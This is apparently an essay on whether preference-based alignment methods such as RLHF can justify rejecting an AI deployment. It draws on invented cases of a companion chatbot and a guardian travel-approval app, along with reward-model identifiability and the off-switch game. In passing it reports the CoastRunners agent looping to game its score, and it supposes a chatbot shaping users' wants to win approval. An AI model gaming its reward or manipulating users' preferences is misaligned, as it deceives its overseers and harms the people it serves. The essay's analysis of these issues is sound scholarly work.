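# Whether preference-based alignment can justify rejecting an AI deployment

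## What it means to reject an AI deployment

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people want them to, or as they should. Developers choose an alignment target, which is whatever the system's behaviour should match, such as a user's instructions, people's preferences, the norms of a community, or some set of moral values. They train the system toward that target and test how close it comes. Deployment is a further step, in which a company or government puts the system into use among people, and somebody has to decide whether to deploy it.

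An AI system that meets its alignment target may still be unfit for use. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats the choice to delegate decisions to an AI system as a separate problem from aligning its values. It finds that much of the alignment literature assumes, mostly without saying so, that people should delegate once the system's values match their own. According to the paper, they also have to consider how far to trust the system's beliefs, and greater capabilities can sometimes make delegation worthwhile even where values differ. A different worry is that a system could match the wishes of everyone who uses it, or fit the customs of the place where it runs, and still seem wrong to deploy.

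People who measure AI by preferences or norms may have no consistent way to voice that worry. A short argument sets out the difficulty:

1. Anyone who judges a deployment wrong has to judge it by the values that apply to it.
2. The values that apply to it are the preferences of its users or the norms of their culture.
3. The system satisfies those preferences or norms.
4. So nobody can correctly judge the deployment wrong.

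The conclusion follows if "satisfies" means "satisfies completely", because a deployment that meets every standard that applies to it violates none of them. Anyone who wants to reject the deployment must therefore deny a premise. Premise 1 is close to a truism. Premise 2 is the main philosophical claim. Premise 3 is a factual claim about a particular system, and developers may have checked only part of it, for instance by asking users whether they like the answers but not what else they care about.

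Few people defend premise 2 in those words, but much alignment practice proceeds as if it were true. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preferentist" for an approach that rests on three assumptions: that preferences adequately represent human values, that human rationality amounts to maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that developers should align AI with the preferences of one or more people to make it safe and keep it in line with human values. The paper describes this approach as the dominant practice and argues against it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) still describes preference optimisation, in which developers train a model toward the answers human annotators favour, as a dominant paradigm, though one under growing criticism. The annotators need not be the people who later use the model, and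 the training signal does not change after developers collect it. Premise 2 concerns the users' own preferences, so if anything it describes this practice too favourably.

The half of premise 2 about norms also resembles views in the literature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and want all the relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on those standards. This is more demanding than fitting a culture's existing norms, because some of the people living under those norms may never have had a chance to negotiate them.

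### Two test cases

Two invented cases put pressure on the two halves of premise 2.

Case A is a companion chatbot. Its users rate it highly and come back every day, and it does what they ask. Over a couple of years, they see their friends less, stop calling their relatives, and end up with few or no human ties. None of them decided at any point to become isolated, and hardly any complain about it.

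The company's figures would look excellent, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks, retention and task completion show only whether a system achieves its deployer's goals, not whether it supports the user's. High ratings get closer to the user's goals, but if talking to the chatbot changes what people want, then the chatbot helps to produce the approval by which the company measures it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that a standard based only on expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect human agency from systems that win compliance by shaping what people want. Case A does not specify which kind of system the chatbot is. It may have weakened its users' interest in other people, or they may simply have found something they like better. A critic may need to know which before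 rejecting it, and the company's data probably could not settle the matter.

In Case B, guardians use an app to approve or forbid travel by their adult relatives. A relative who wants to leave town files a request, and the guardian receives a notice and decides with one tap. The community's norms support the arrangement, since most people there think guardians should make these decisions. The guardians are the app's users and like it, and it works without error. The relatives are affected parties, meaning people whose lives the deployment changes whether or not they use the system. In the basic version of the case, some of them object.

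In a variant of case B, everyone affected approves of the app, including the adults it keeps at home. Their approval might be a considered judgement, or it might be an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk or shifted to fit the options they have.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes three objections to treating people's choices as the measure of good AI, and each corresponds to one of the cases. First, people have preferences for things that harm them, whether from ignorance, from addiction or because they discount the future too steeply. Case A may be an instance. Second, people have preferences about how others should live, and a system that counts those automatically can restrict the others' freedom, which is the problem in case B. Third, preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that a person with few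 opportunities and little hope may become reconciled to deprivation more easily than someone from better circumstances. In the variant, there is reason to suspect this kind of adaptation but not enough to confirm it. The variant is also the hardest of the three cases for a critic, because no one dissents.

### Repair, a new target, or rejection

People who object to an AI system can mean different things. Some mean that the system fails to meet its target, and they want it repaired before or during use. For example, the travel app needs repair if it sends a request to the wrong guardian.

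Others mean that the target is wrong and that the developers should choose another. Gabriel gives the example of the computer game CoastRunners, in which an artificial agent learned to maximise its score by looping in circles without finishing the race. The agent's designers had picked a measure that did not capture what they wanted.

To reject an AI deployment is to judge that nobody should deploy the system, even if it meets its target. Someone who rejects case B thinks the community should not have the app at all, even if it were faster or the guardians were better informed.

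The line between asking for a new target and rejecting a deployment is not always sharp. Developers could keep the chatbot in case A and train it to serve its users' long-term interests, so that it encouraged them to spend evenings with friends. It is debatable whether this would be the same product, but the developers would still have a product. A similar change would not work in case B, because the guardian's button would serve no purpose in an app that followed the wishes of the relative who wants to travel. A critic who demands that target has in effect rejected the app.

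*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) examines a dispute over facial recognition that shows the difference between repairing a system and rejecting it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, tested Amazon's Rekognition software by comparing photographs of members of Congress with publicly available arrest photos. The software falsely matched 28 members, 40 per cent of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the software was biased and unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon's team replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold, the degree of certainty at which the software reports a match, lower than Amazon recommends for high-risk tasks. On that view, the remedy is a better setting. A handful of American cities, however, had banned their own agencies from using facial recognition, for reasons that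 included surveillance, the interests of local communities and social prejudice. Making the software more accurate would not answer an objection to surveillance, and might strengthen it.

Dobbe and colleagues present a choice between making cities ready for the tools and making the tools ready for cities, and both options end with the tools in use. But elsewhere in the paper, they hold that not designing the system should remain an option when stakeholders cannot agree on a design and dissent persists. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, similarly want technologists to ask early whether to develop certain technologies at all, before past choices limit later ones. These recommendations concern whether to build a system, while the question of rejecting a deployment arises once the system exists, when it may work very well and people may be waiting to use it.

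Rejecting a deployment also involves comparing it with the outside option, what would happen without the system. In case A, users may have a circle of friends to turn to, or some may be alone at home. In case B, guardians without the app can still refuse permission to travel by telephone, so a defender could argue that the app merely saves relatives a wait. A critic might reply that the app makes control easier to exercise and harder to evade, or that supplying tools for the practice is wrong whatever would happen otherwise. Only the first reply depends on how guardians behaved before the app existed.

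### What each target would count as success

How often a critic has to go as far as rejecting a deployment depends on what the AI is meant to be aligned with. Gabriel distinguishes six possible answers and finds some difficulty with each.

| Target | The system succeeds when it does | Difficulty that Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what a person tells it to do | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold |
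| Expressed intentions | what the person means it to do | People form intentions that are irrational, misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour shows that he or she prefers | People want things that harm them, want to control others, and adapt to deprivation |
| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and informed | Full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with harmful ends |
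| Interests | what is objectively best for the person | Something can be in a person's interest, such as stealing, without being permissible |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | Someone has to decide which values count, and who may choose them |

The chatbot in case A easily meets the first three targets. The result for informed preferences is less certain. Some users would never have started if they had been shown how the next two years would go, while others might carry on anyway. The chatbot probably misses the target of interests, because Gabriel includes social relationships, along with health, autonomy and a sense of self-worth, among the goods that the most widespread accounts of well-being agree on. A critic who accepts interests as the target can say that the chatbot misses it and ask for the chatbot to be fixed. If the critic accepts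 only revealed preferences, they have to say that deploying the chatbot is wrong even though it meets its target, and the numbered argument rules out that position.

Revealed preferences are also hard to identify, even if they are the right target. Many different sets of aims can explain the same behaviour, so an observer has to make contestable assumptions about human rationality to infer any one of them. People also reveal preferences only about the choices they face. Users of the chatbot choose each evening whether to talk to it or do something else, but they never get to choose between whole lives with and without it.

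In case B, the result depends on which person the target refers to. If it is the guardian, the app succeeds by the first three measures and very likely by the fourth, but if it is a relative who wants to leave, the app fails at once. Gabriel discusses the list mainly for one person and one AI system, so the list alone does not determine whether the target should refer to the guardian or the relative.

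The last target, values, does not necessarily rule out the app in case B. Gabriel means values "as defined by the individual or society", and he notes that in practice developers would have to align AI with beliefs about value, since they cannot align it with value itself. If a community believes in guardianship, the app satisfies those beliefs. Read that way, the values target is norm-based, meaning that the accepted norms of a culture or community determine it. Revealed and informed preferences are preference-based targets, which depend on what some people choose, want or would want if informed. But Gabriel also treats serious conflict with human interests as a rough limit on acceptable development and use, alongside safety, and looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could fairly accept.

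### Where values get their authority

Whether premise 2 is true depends partly on what values are. This is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements mean and what could make them true. Four accounts of values are most relevant to the premise.

Relativism is the view that value judgements are true or false only relative to the standards of some person or group. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), "polygamy is wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Relativists disagree about whether the relevant standards are those of the people judging or the people being judged.

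Conventionalism is the view that values come from social agreement or practice and have no authority beyond it. *What Is Conventionalism about Moral Rights and Duties?* (Nieswandt, 2018) defends a more moderate version, in which the rules of a practice create duties for individuals only if the practice is justified.

Realism is the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or wants. Philosophers also use the word for a weaker claim, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), that moral judgements aim to report facts and some of them succeed. The stronger view, which the Encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* labels "robust", is the one that would let a critic hold that everyone in the variant of case B is mistaken.

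Constructivism is the view that values are whatever a specified procedure of reasoning or agreement would yield. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains that, unlike robust realism, constructivism denies that moral truths are independent of what rational agents would agree to under the right conditions.

Realists and constructivists can both deny premise 2, since on either account the values that apply to a deployment may differ from what its users want and from what their neighbours accept. Conventionalists come closest to accepting the part of the premise about norms. A relativist abroad can condemn the app in case B if she judges it by her own society's standards, but apparently not if she judges the guardians by theirs. Gabriel and Ghazavi raise the same issue in a note. Their advice to guard against moral error in design assumes that such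 error is possible, which some metaethical views dispute. They then ask what to say about the design of technology when a whole society is in error, a question that the variant of case B raises on a small scale.

Critics also differ in whether they appeal to standards that the people they criticize already accept (internal criticism) or to standards that those people do not accept (external criticism). Gabriel gives an example of each, though not under those names. Critics of parole-recommendation algorithms in the United States made an internal criticism when they objected that the software departed from ideas of fairness on which the country's own criminal justice system rests. Gabriel himself claims that designers may need to constrain a technology where a practice is oppressive, even if the practice has wide support in that society. For the people who support the practice, this criticism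 is external.

An internal critic can object to a good deal. If the users in case A still believe that friendship matters more than entertainment, a critic can hold them to that belief. In case B, the community may entrust travel decisions to guardians on the understanding that guardians act for their relatives' good. If so, a guardian who uses the app to keep his sister from a better job breaks the community's own rule. But this objection is to a particular use of the app, and it supports repair, such as a right of appeal, more readily than rejection. In the variant, an internal critic has to find a standard that the whole community accepts and has failed to apply, and there may be none. An external critic does not need such a standard, but she has to explain why her own standards bind people who do not share them.

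## What preference training can say about whether to deploy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference optimisation, starts from people's comparisons of a system's replies. Each comparison records only that somebody preferred one reply to another, and it is doubtful whether any number of them could count for or against deploying the chatbot in case A. A company that defended the chatbot by pointing out that human preferences shaped it from the start would therefore probably not be giving a reason to deploy it.

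### From comparisons to a trained system

OpenAI used RLHF to build its InstructGPT models, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the procedure:

1. The researchers hired about 40 contractors ("labellers"), who wrote examples of good replies to prompts. They then trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate the examples.
2. The labellers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, which yields a set of pairs, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives every reply a single number, its reward.
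3. The researchers adjusted the language model so that its replies earned high rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from the model that came out of step 1.

Developers rely on comparisons because, according to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), they are often easier to collect and more reliable than absolute scores. A labeller may not know whether a reply deserves six or seven out of ten, but still be sure that it is better than another reply. These judgements are still rough. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people make them under instructions, within a culture and under time pressure, and that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

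To turn comparisons into rewards, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y1 and y2 are two replies to the same prompt, r is the reward, and the function σ converts the difference in their rewards into the probability that a labeller prefers y1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, which approaches 100 per cent as y1's reward rises further above y2's. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

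### The missing zero point

The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. If two replies have rewards of 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that labellers will prefer the better reply about 73 per cent of the time. Rewards of −8 and −9 also differ by 1, so they give the same prediction. If we read positive rewards as benefit and negative ones as harm, both replies are good in the first case and both are very harmful in the second. Hiring more labellers would not help distinguish the two cases, because the model predicts the same choices in both.

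The same holds for any constant c, since (r(y1) + c) − (r(y2) + c) = r(y1) − r(y2). The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so the comparisons don't even determine whether the best reply to one prompt is better than the worst reply to another.

It might seem that the constant would matter in step 3, when the developers train the language model against the rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that it does not. The system that best balances reward against the penalty gives reply y to prompt x with probability

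π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the model from step 1, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c to every reward for the prompt multiplies each numerator by e^(c/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, and the two cancel. For example, suppose that only two replies are possible, that the model from step 1 gives them equal chances, and that β is 0.5. After training, the system gives the better reply about 88 per cent of the time, whether the rewards are 2 and 1 or −8 and −9.

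Statisticians have long known about this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits a 1957 paper with working out when the model is identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine its scores. The usual remedy is a convention, such as the requirement in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) that all the scores sum to zero. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their rewards so that the labellers' own example replies averaged zero. On that scale, a reward of −3 means that a reply is worse than what a labeller would typically have written, not that it is worse than no reply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of utility.

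Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study systems that act over many steps. Comparisons between complete trajectories, or whole courses of events, leave a constant undetermined, even with unlimited data and a correct model of people's errors. The constant can be determined if people may compare fragments of any length, including an empty trajectory in which nothing happens.

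Skalse and colleagues also explain why engineers can often ignore this kind of ambiguity. It is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application, as is often the case when computing the best behaviour. But it matters when deciding whether to deploy. To find out whether the chatbot in case A is worth having, its developers would have to average its rewards over all the prompts it will receive and check whether the average is above or below zero, and they could make that average anything they liked by choosing different constants.

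They can still compare two versions of the chatbot on the same prompts, because the constants cancel when they subtract one average from the other. Preference data can therefore support repair by showing that a new version is better than the old one. Returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025, is also a choice between versions. But these comparisons don't show whether either version is better than having no chatbot.

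### Refusal, or no system, as an option

Developers can supply a zero point by including a refusal among the replies. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does so for systems that answer legal questions from retrieved material. When the material does not contain the answer, the researchers' rule ranks abstaining above attempting an answer. Starting from 100 questions, each with six variants of the retrieved material, they made 3,600 comparisons and kept 1,220 after discarding ties. Labellers could make the same judgement instead of a rule. If the developers then set the reward for abstaining at 0, a negative reward means that an answer is worse than no answer.

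Another method is to add an absolute label. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), labellers judge whether each reply is safe or unsafe, and also compare how harmful the replies are. The researchers use both kinds of data to train a cost model, on which higher numbers mean greater harm. The labels work like comparisons between each reply and an imaginary one with a cost of 0, on the boundary between safe and unsafe. A cost of 2 now means an 88 per cent predicted chance that labellers will call the reply unsafe, and a cost of 1 means a 73 per cent chance. Costs of −8 and −9 mean that they will almost certainly call both replies safe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the last step of the method, which maximises reward while holding the average cost below a limit that would be meaningless if the costs had no fixed level.

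*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that a cost model trained on pairs must rank one reply as less safe even when both are harmless. In its examples, the Safe RLHF model scored harmless replies at 0.80 and 0.70, on the unsafe side, while a model trained only on safe and unsafe labels scored them at 0.05 and 0.35. The researchers presumably picked these examples to illustrate the fault, so the examples do not show how common it is.

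All of this helps in judging whether a particular reply is better than none. It helps less in deciding whether to deploy, because an assistant that declines to answer is still in use. In case B, if the app refuses to process a request, the relative has no permission and stays at home, whereas without the app she can telephone her guardian. The developers would have to offer "no system at all" as a separate option, for example by asking people whether they would rather have the chatbot or the app than do without it. This would measure having no system on the same scale as having one, at least for the people they asked.

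The developers may not ask everyone who matters. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that its labellers were not the users who had written the prompts, and might have misread what those users wanted. People who are affected by a system but do not use it are even further removed from the labelling. If the developers of the app in case B ask only guardians, they will learn that guardians would rather have the app, but not whether the other people it affects would.

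Asking the relatives as well only partly solves the problem. Suppose 73 guardians prefer having the app and 27 relatives prefer not having it. The Bradley-Terry model gives the app a lead of 1 over having no app. It would give the same lead if all 100 people leaned mildly toward the app and each chose it 73 per cent of the time, although a critic would regard these as very different communities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that real preferences often violate the model's assumptions, which include that annotators do not differ from one another and that a single number can capture a preference. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another in about 27 per cent of comparisons.

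Preference training can also miss effects that build up over many conversations. In the reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, each episode consisted of one prompt, one reply and a reward for that reply, so nothing in it corresponded to a user's second year with a companion chatbot. In case A, each chat may be better for the user than no chat that evening, but two years of chats may still leave the user worse off. Labellers could in principle compare longer periods, but they would need to know how those periods turned out.

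Early in the project, the InstructGPT researchers asked labellers whether a reply was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the replies. Instead, they asked narrower questions, such as whether a reply contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. This was probably sensible, since a labeller who sees one reply has little basis for predicting its consequences. But a critic of case A is concerned with those consequences, and would need evidence about users' lives to support the criticism.

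### The off-switch game

Some theoretical work on preferences includes switching off as an option from the start. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, compared with 0 if the robot is off. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch.

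| Robot's choice | Result if the human would allow the action | Result if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +4 and 0.4 to its being worth −10. The expected values are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1.6
- Switching off: 0
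- Waiting: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

Waiting is best because the human allows the action when it is worth +4 and stops it when it is worth −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Zero is a convention here too, since adding 100 to every payoff would change the three results to 98.4, 100 and 102.4 without changing the robot's choice. But unlike ordinary preference training, this setup includes "off" as one of the outcomes, so the robot can find that acting is worse than being off.

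The result depends on the human's judgement. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. In the numerical example, if the human chose wrongly three times in ten, regardless of U, waiting would still be worth 0.48. At four times in ten, it would be worth −0.16, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error. Case A raises a different problem, which the original game does not cover. In the game, U is fixed before anyone moves, whereas the chatbot in Case A may have changed what its users want by the time they decide whether to keep it.

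One person's preferences determine every payoff in the game. If a guardian plays the human's part in case B, then +4 and −10 measure what an action is worth to the guardian. The relative's interests affect these numbers only to the extent that the guardian cares about them. The paper mentions that, at the extreme, the human could represent the whole human race. Someone would then have to combine many people's utilities into one, and the paper leaves even the case of two humans to future work. It also considers a designer who has to program the robot before knowing which customer will own it. The designer might learn the range of possible utilities from market research on the customer base, so the preferences that count are still those of customers.

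A company deciding whether to deploy a system is somewhat like the robot in the game. It can deploy, hold back, or propose the deployment and let other people decide. By analogy, it has reason to ask when it is unsure and those people would judge well. But the result holds no matter who plays the human's part, so it cannot settle whom the company should ask.

### How widely alignment research relies on preferences

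Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed alignment papers to see what researchers take human values to be. They started from four highly cited works, including the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They narrowed these to 94, partly to exclude papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing and partly because their time was limited. Five of the co-authors annotated the papers, with two reading each one and answering a fixed list of questions about it.

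They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91 per cent name no particular group whose values the AI should follow. Only 9 per cent treat principles as the basis of values. The annotators agreed much more on some questions than on others, as the table shows using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

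| Question about each paper | Main finding | Annotators agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it define or describe values? | 79% do not | 75% | 0.22 |
| Does it treat values as preferences or principles? | 82% preferences | 86% | 0.47 |
| Does it state whose values to follow? | 91% do not | 80% | 0.30 |
| Does it treat values as static or changing? | 53% static | 51% | 0.13 |
| Is its account of values "thin", or "thick" with social context? | 66% thin | 53% | 0.24 |

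Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85 per cent, but the fifteen figures they report average about 70 per cent. Kappa can be low because nearly all the answers are the same, and an adjusted measure in the paper gives higher values for the three main questions, between 0.50 and 0.71. The finding about preferences therefore looks fairly solid, and the one about definitions less so. The claims about static values and thin accounts rest on questions where the annotators agreed only about half the time. The sample may also exaggerate the role of preferences, because the four starting papers mostly concern training from human feedback, and papers that cite them are likely to use similar methods.

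Even so, given the 91 per cent figure, most of these papers would probably give a critic of case B little guidance on whether the relatives count. The InstructGPT researchers, whom Smart and colleagues quote, were more specific. They wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of particular people, mostly their labellers and themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also restate the preferentist assumptions more exactly, as a cluster of four theses:

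1. A person's behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. To be aligned with one person, an AI system should act so as to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
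4. To be aligned with several people, it should do the same for their aggregate preferences.

In their view, most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these theses. Preference training relies on thesis 1 in the form of Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose an option with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is its expected utility and β measures how reliably they choose well. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people often depart from the best choice in systematic ways, such as fearing losses more than they value equal gains. They also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. A user who would rather talk to the chatbot than see a friend may be weighing convenience against loyalty, and the reward records only which one the user put first.

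Someone who accepts all four theses can still consider the outside option. They could compare the community in case B with and without the app, count the relatives' preferences along with the guardians', and reject the app if the total favours doing without it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such totals reliably track people's welfare or what is morally acceptable, which is one reason they would align AI with standards for its social role instead. But a preferentist can attempt the comparison, given evidence about how people, including those who never use the app, would fare without it and what they would prefer.

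## When preferences themselves count against a deployment

A preferentist can reject a system that its users like without appealing to anything except what people want. The argument that nobody can correctly judge a deployment wrong counts only the users' preferences and takes their approval at face value. A preferentist can do neither of these things and still reject a deployment on any of four conditions:

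1. People prefer that the system not exist. On balance, those whose preferences count would rather do without it, however well it works.
2. Affected parties prefer to do without it, once the preferences of people who do not use the system count along with those of its users.
3. Informed people would prefer to do without it. What matters here is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully.
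4. People prefer not to have the preferences that the system encourages, or not to act on them.

| Condition | Case A: the chatbot | Case B: some relatives object to the app | Variant of case B: everyone approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer that it not exist | Unlikely, since hardly any users complain | No, if only guardians count | No |
| Affected parties prefer to do without it | Yes, if friends and family lose more than users gain | Yes, if the relatives' objections outweigh the guardians' approval | No |
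| Informed people would prefer to do without it | Yes, for users who would never have started | The relatives still object, and some guardians might join them | Unclear |
| People prefer not to have the preferences it encourages | Yes, for users who wish they still wanted company | Could go either way | Only if the adults at home wish they wanted to leave |

### Preferring that a system not exist

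Someone can use a product every day and still wish nobody had it. Suppose a user in case A has friends who all spend their evenings with the chatbot. She has nobody to call, so she talks to it too. She prefers the chatbot to an empty evening, but she would like it best if the chatbot disappeared and her friends had time for her again. Her behaviour does not reveal this wish because she can choose only for herself, so somebody would have to ask her about it.

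Pollsters have asked Americans similar questions about AI in general, and the answers depend heavily on the alternatives. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Most of its policy questions made people choose between two options. When the choice was between a ban on more powerful systems and safety standards, 21 per cent chose the ban and 66 per cent chose the standards. But when the alternative was no rules, 63 per cent chose a temporary ban and 17 per cent chose no rules. The word "temporary" may explain some of the difference, but the alternative probably explains more, since voters also preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8.

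It therefore makes little sense to ask people whether they want to ban a kind of AI without telling them what they would get instead. When a company is deciding whether to deploy a system, the relevant alternative to a ban is the system it proposes to release. If that system has no safeguards, the fact that people would accept a safer one is not a reason to deploy it.

Other recent polls suggest that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent too slow, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The advocacy group Public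 Citizen (2026) cites a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 80 per cent of voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, though few people would probably oppose one.

Some of the evidence concerns beliefs about risk. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. Someone who believes this might still want the technology developed with safeguards.

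People seem more willing to reject something specific and nearby. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area, 21 per cent supported them and 30 per cent were neutral. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 57 per cent supported banning a local data centre built without AI-specific rules.

All of these questions concern AI development as a whole or data centers, not specific products such as a companion chatbot or a travel app. Most of them also measure how many people hold a view but not how much it matters to them. If a national poll did find a majority against companion chatbots, most of that majority would probably not use them, and a defender of the chatbots could ask why their preferences should count.

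### Counting people who do not use the system

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, hold that AI assistants should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, and that their design should take account of non-users. The relatives in case B have an obvious claim of this kind. Suppose that 100 guardians each value the app at 1, and that 50 relatives who want to travel each value it at −3. The total is 100 − 150 = −50, so the preferences of the affected parties count against the app. (This assumes that we can put different people's preferences on a common scale, which many economists doubt.)

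Now suppose that 600 neighbours never use the app but like knowing that someone is supervising the relatives, and each values this at 0.1. The total rises to +10 and the app passes, so the neighbours' preferences override the relatives' own on whether the relatives may leave town.

Many philosophers who count preferences have therefore wanted to leave some out. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), the economist John Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasons that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else. Excluding antisocial preferences would deal with guardians who enjoy refusing requests, but not with neighbours who sincerely believe that supervision is good for the relatives.

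In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin makes a distinction that does exclude the neighbours. Personal preferences concern what someone gets for himself, while external preferences concern what other people get. A guardian's preference for the app is personal if he likes it because it saves him a telephone call, and external if he likes it because he thinks his sister ought to stay at home. If only a fifth of each guardian's approval is personal, the total becomes 20 − 150 = −130, and the app fails.

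Dworkin's distinction also excludes kind wishes for other people. In case A, a woman who misses getting calls from her brother has a personal preference against the chatbot. If she also thinks he would be better off with friends, that preference is external and does not count. Among poll respondents who want AI slowed, a truck driver who fears losing his job has a personal reason, but someone who finds it degrading for other people to confide in machines has an external one. A preferentist who uses this filter to reject the app in case B must also discard much of the public's possible objection to the chatbot in case A.

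There is a more basic objection to any such filter:

1. A purely preference-based standard weighs preferences by how many people hold them and how strongly.
2. Antisocial and external preferences can be common, strong and sincere.
3. Anyone who excludes them must therefore have a reason other than number and strength.
4. That reason is a value judgement, and it does not come from the preferences themselves.

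Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly point out that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not determine which preferences are acceptable. A guardian could use it to find the most efficient way to keep his sister at home, but not to decide whether he should want to keep her there.

The best reply is that counting preferences already rests on the value judgement that everyone's preferences matter equally, and that the filter follows from it. Dworkin argues that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. If a guardian wants the app, his preference is counted along with that of every neighbour who sides with him, while his sister's wish to travel counts for less because other people think she should not travel. If we want to treat their preferences equally, we should ignore what third parties think each of them deserves.

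The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nothing is counted twice here. Each neighbour has one preference, which counts once, and ignoring it would treat the neighbour as less than equal. Hart seems to be right about the counting, but Dworkin's argument can survive without the claim of double counting, because it is still odd for a procedure that is supposed to give the sister equal weight to let her neighbours' low opinion of her claims decide the result.

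The reply does show that the filter is not an arbitrary addition. It also concedes that the standard depends on a moral principle of equality, which is not itself one of the preferences. Many people in case B may reject that principle, since they think that a guardian's view of a relative's travel should outweigh the relative's own. A preferentist can reject the app, but to these people the criticism is external, and the preferentist has to defend equality to them in some way other than by counting preferences. (Theories of what people could reasonably reject are one attempt to do so.)

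### When the people who stay at home approve

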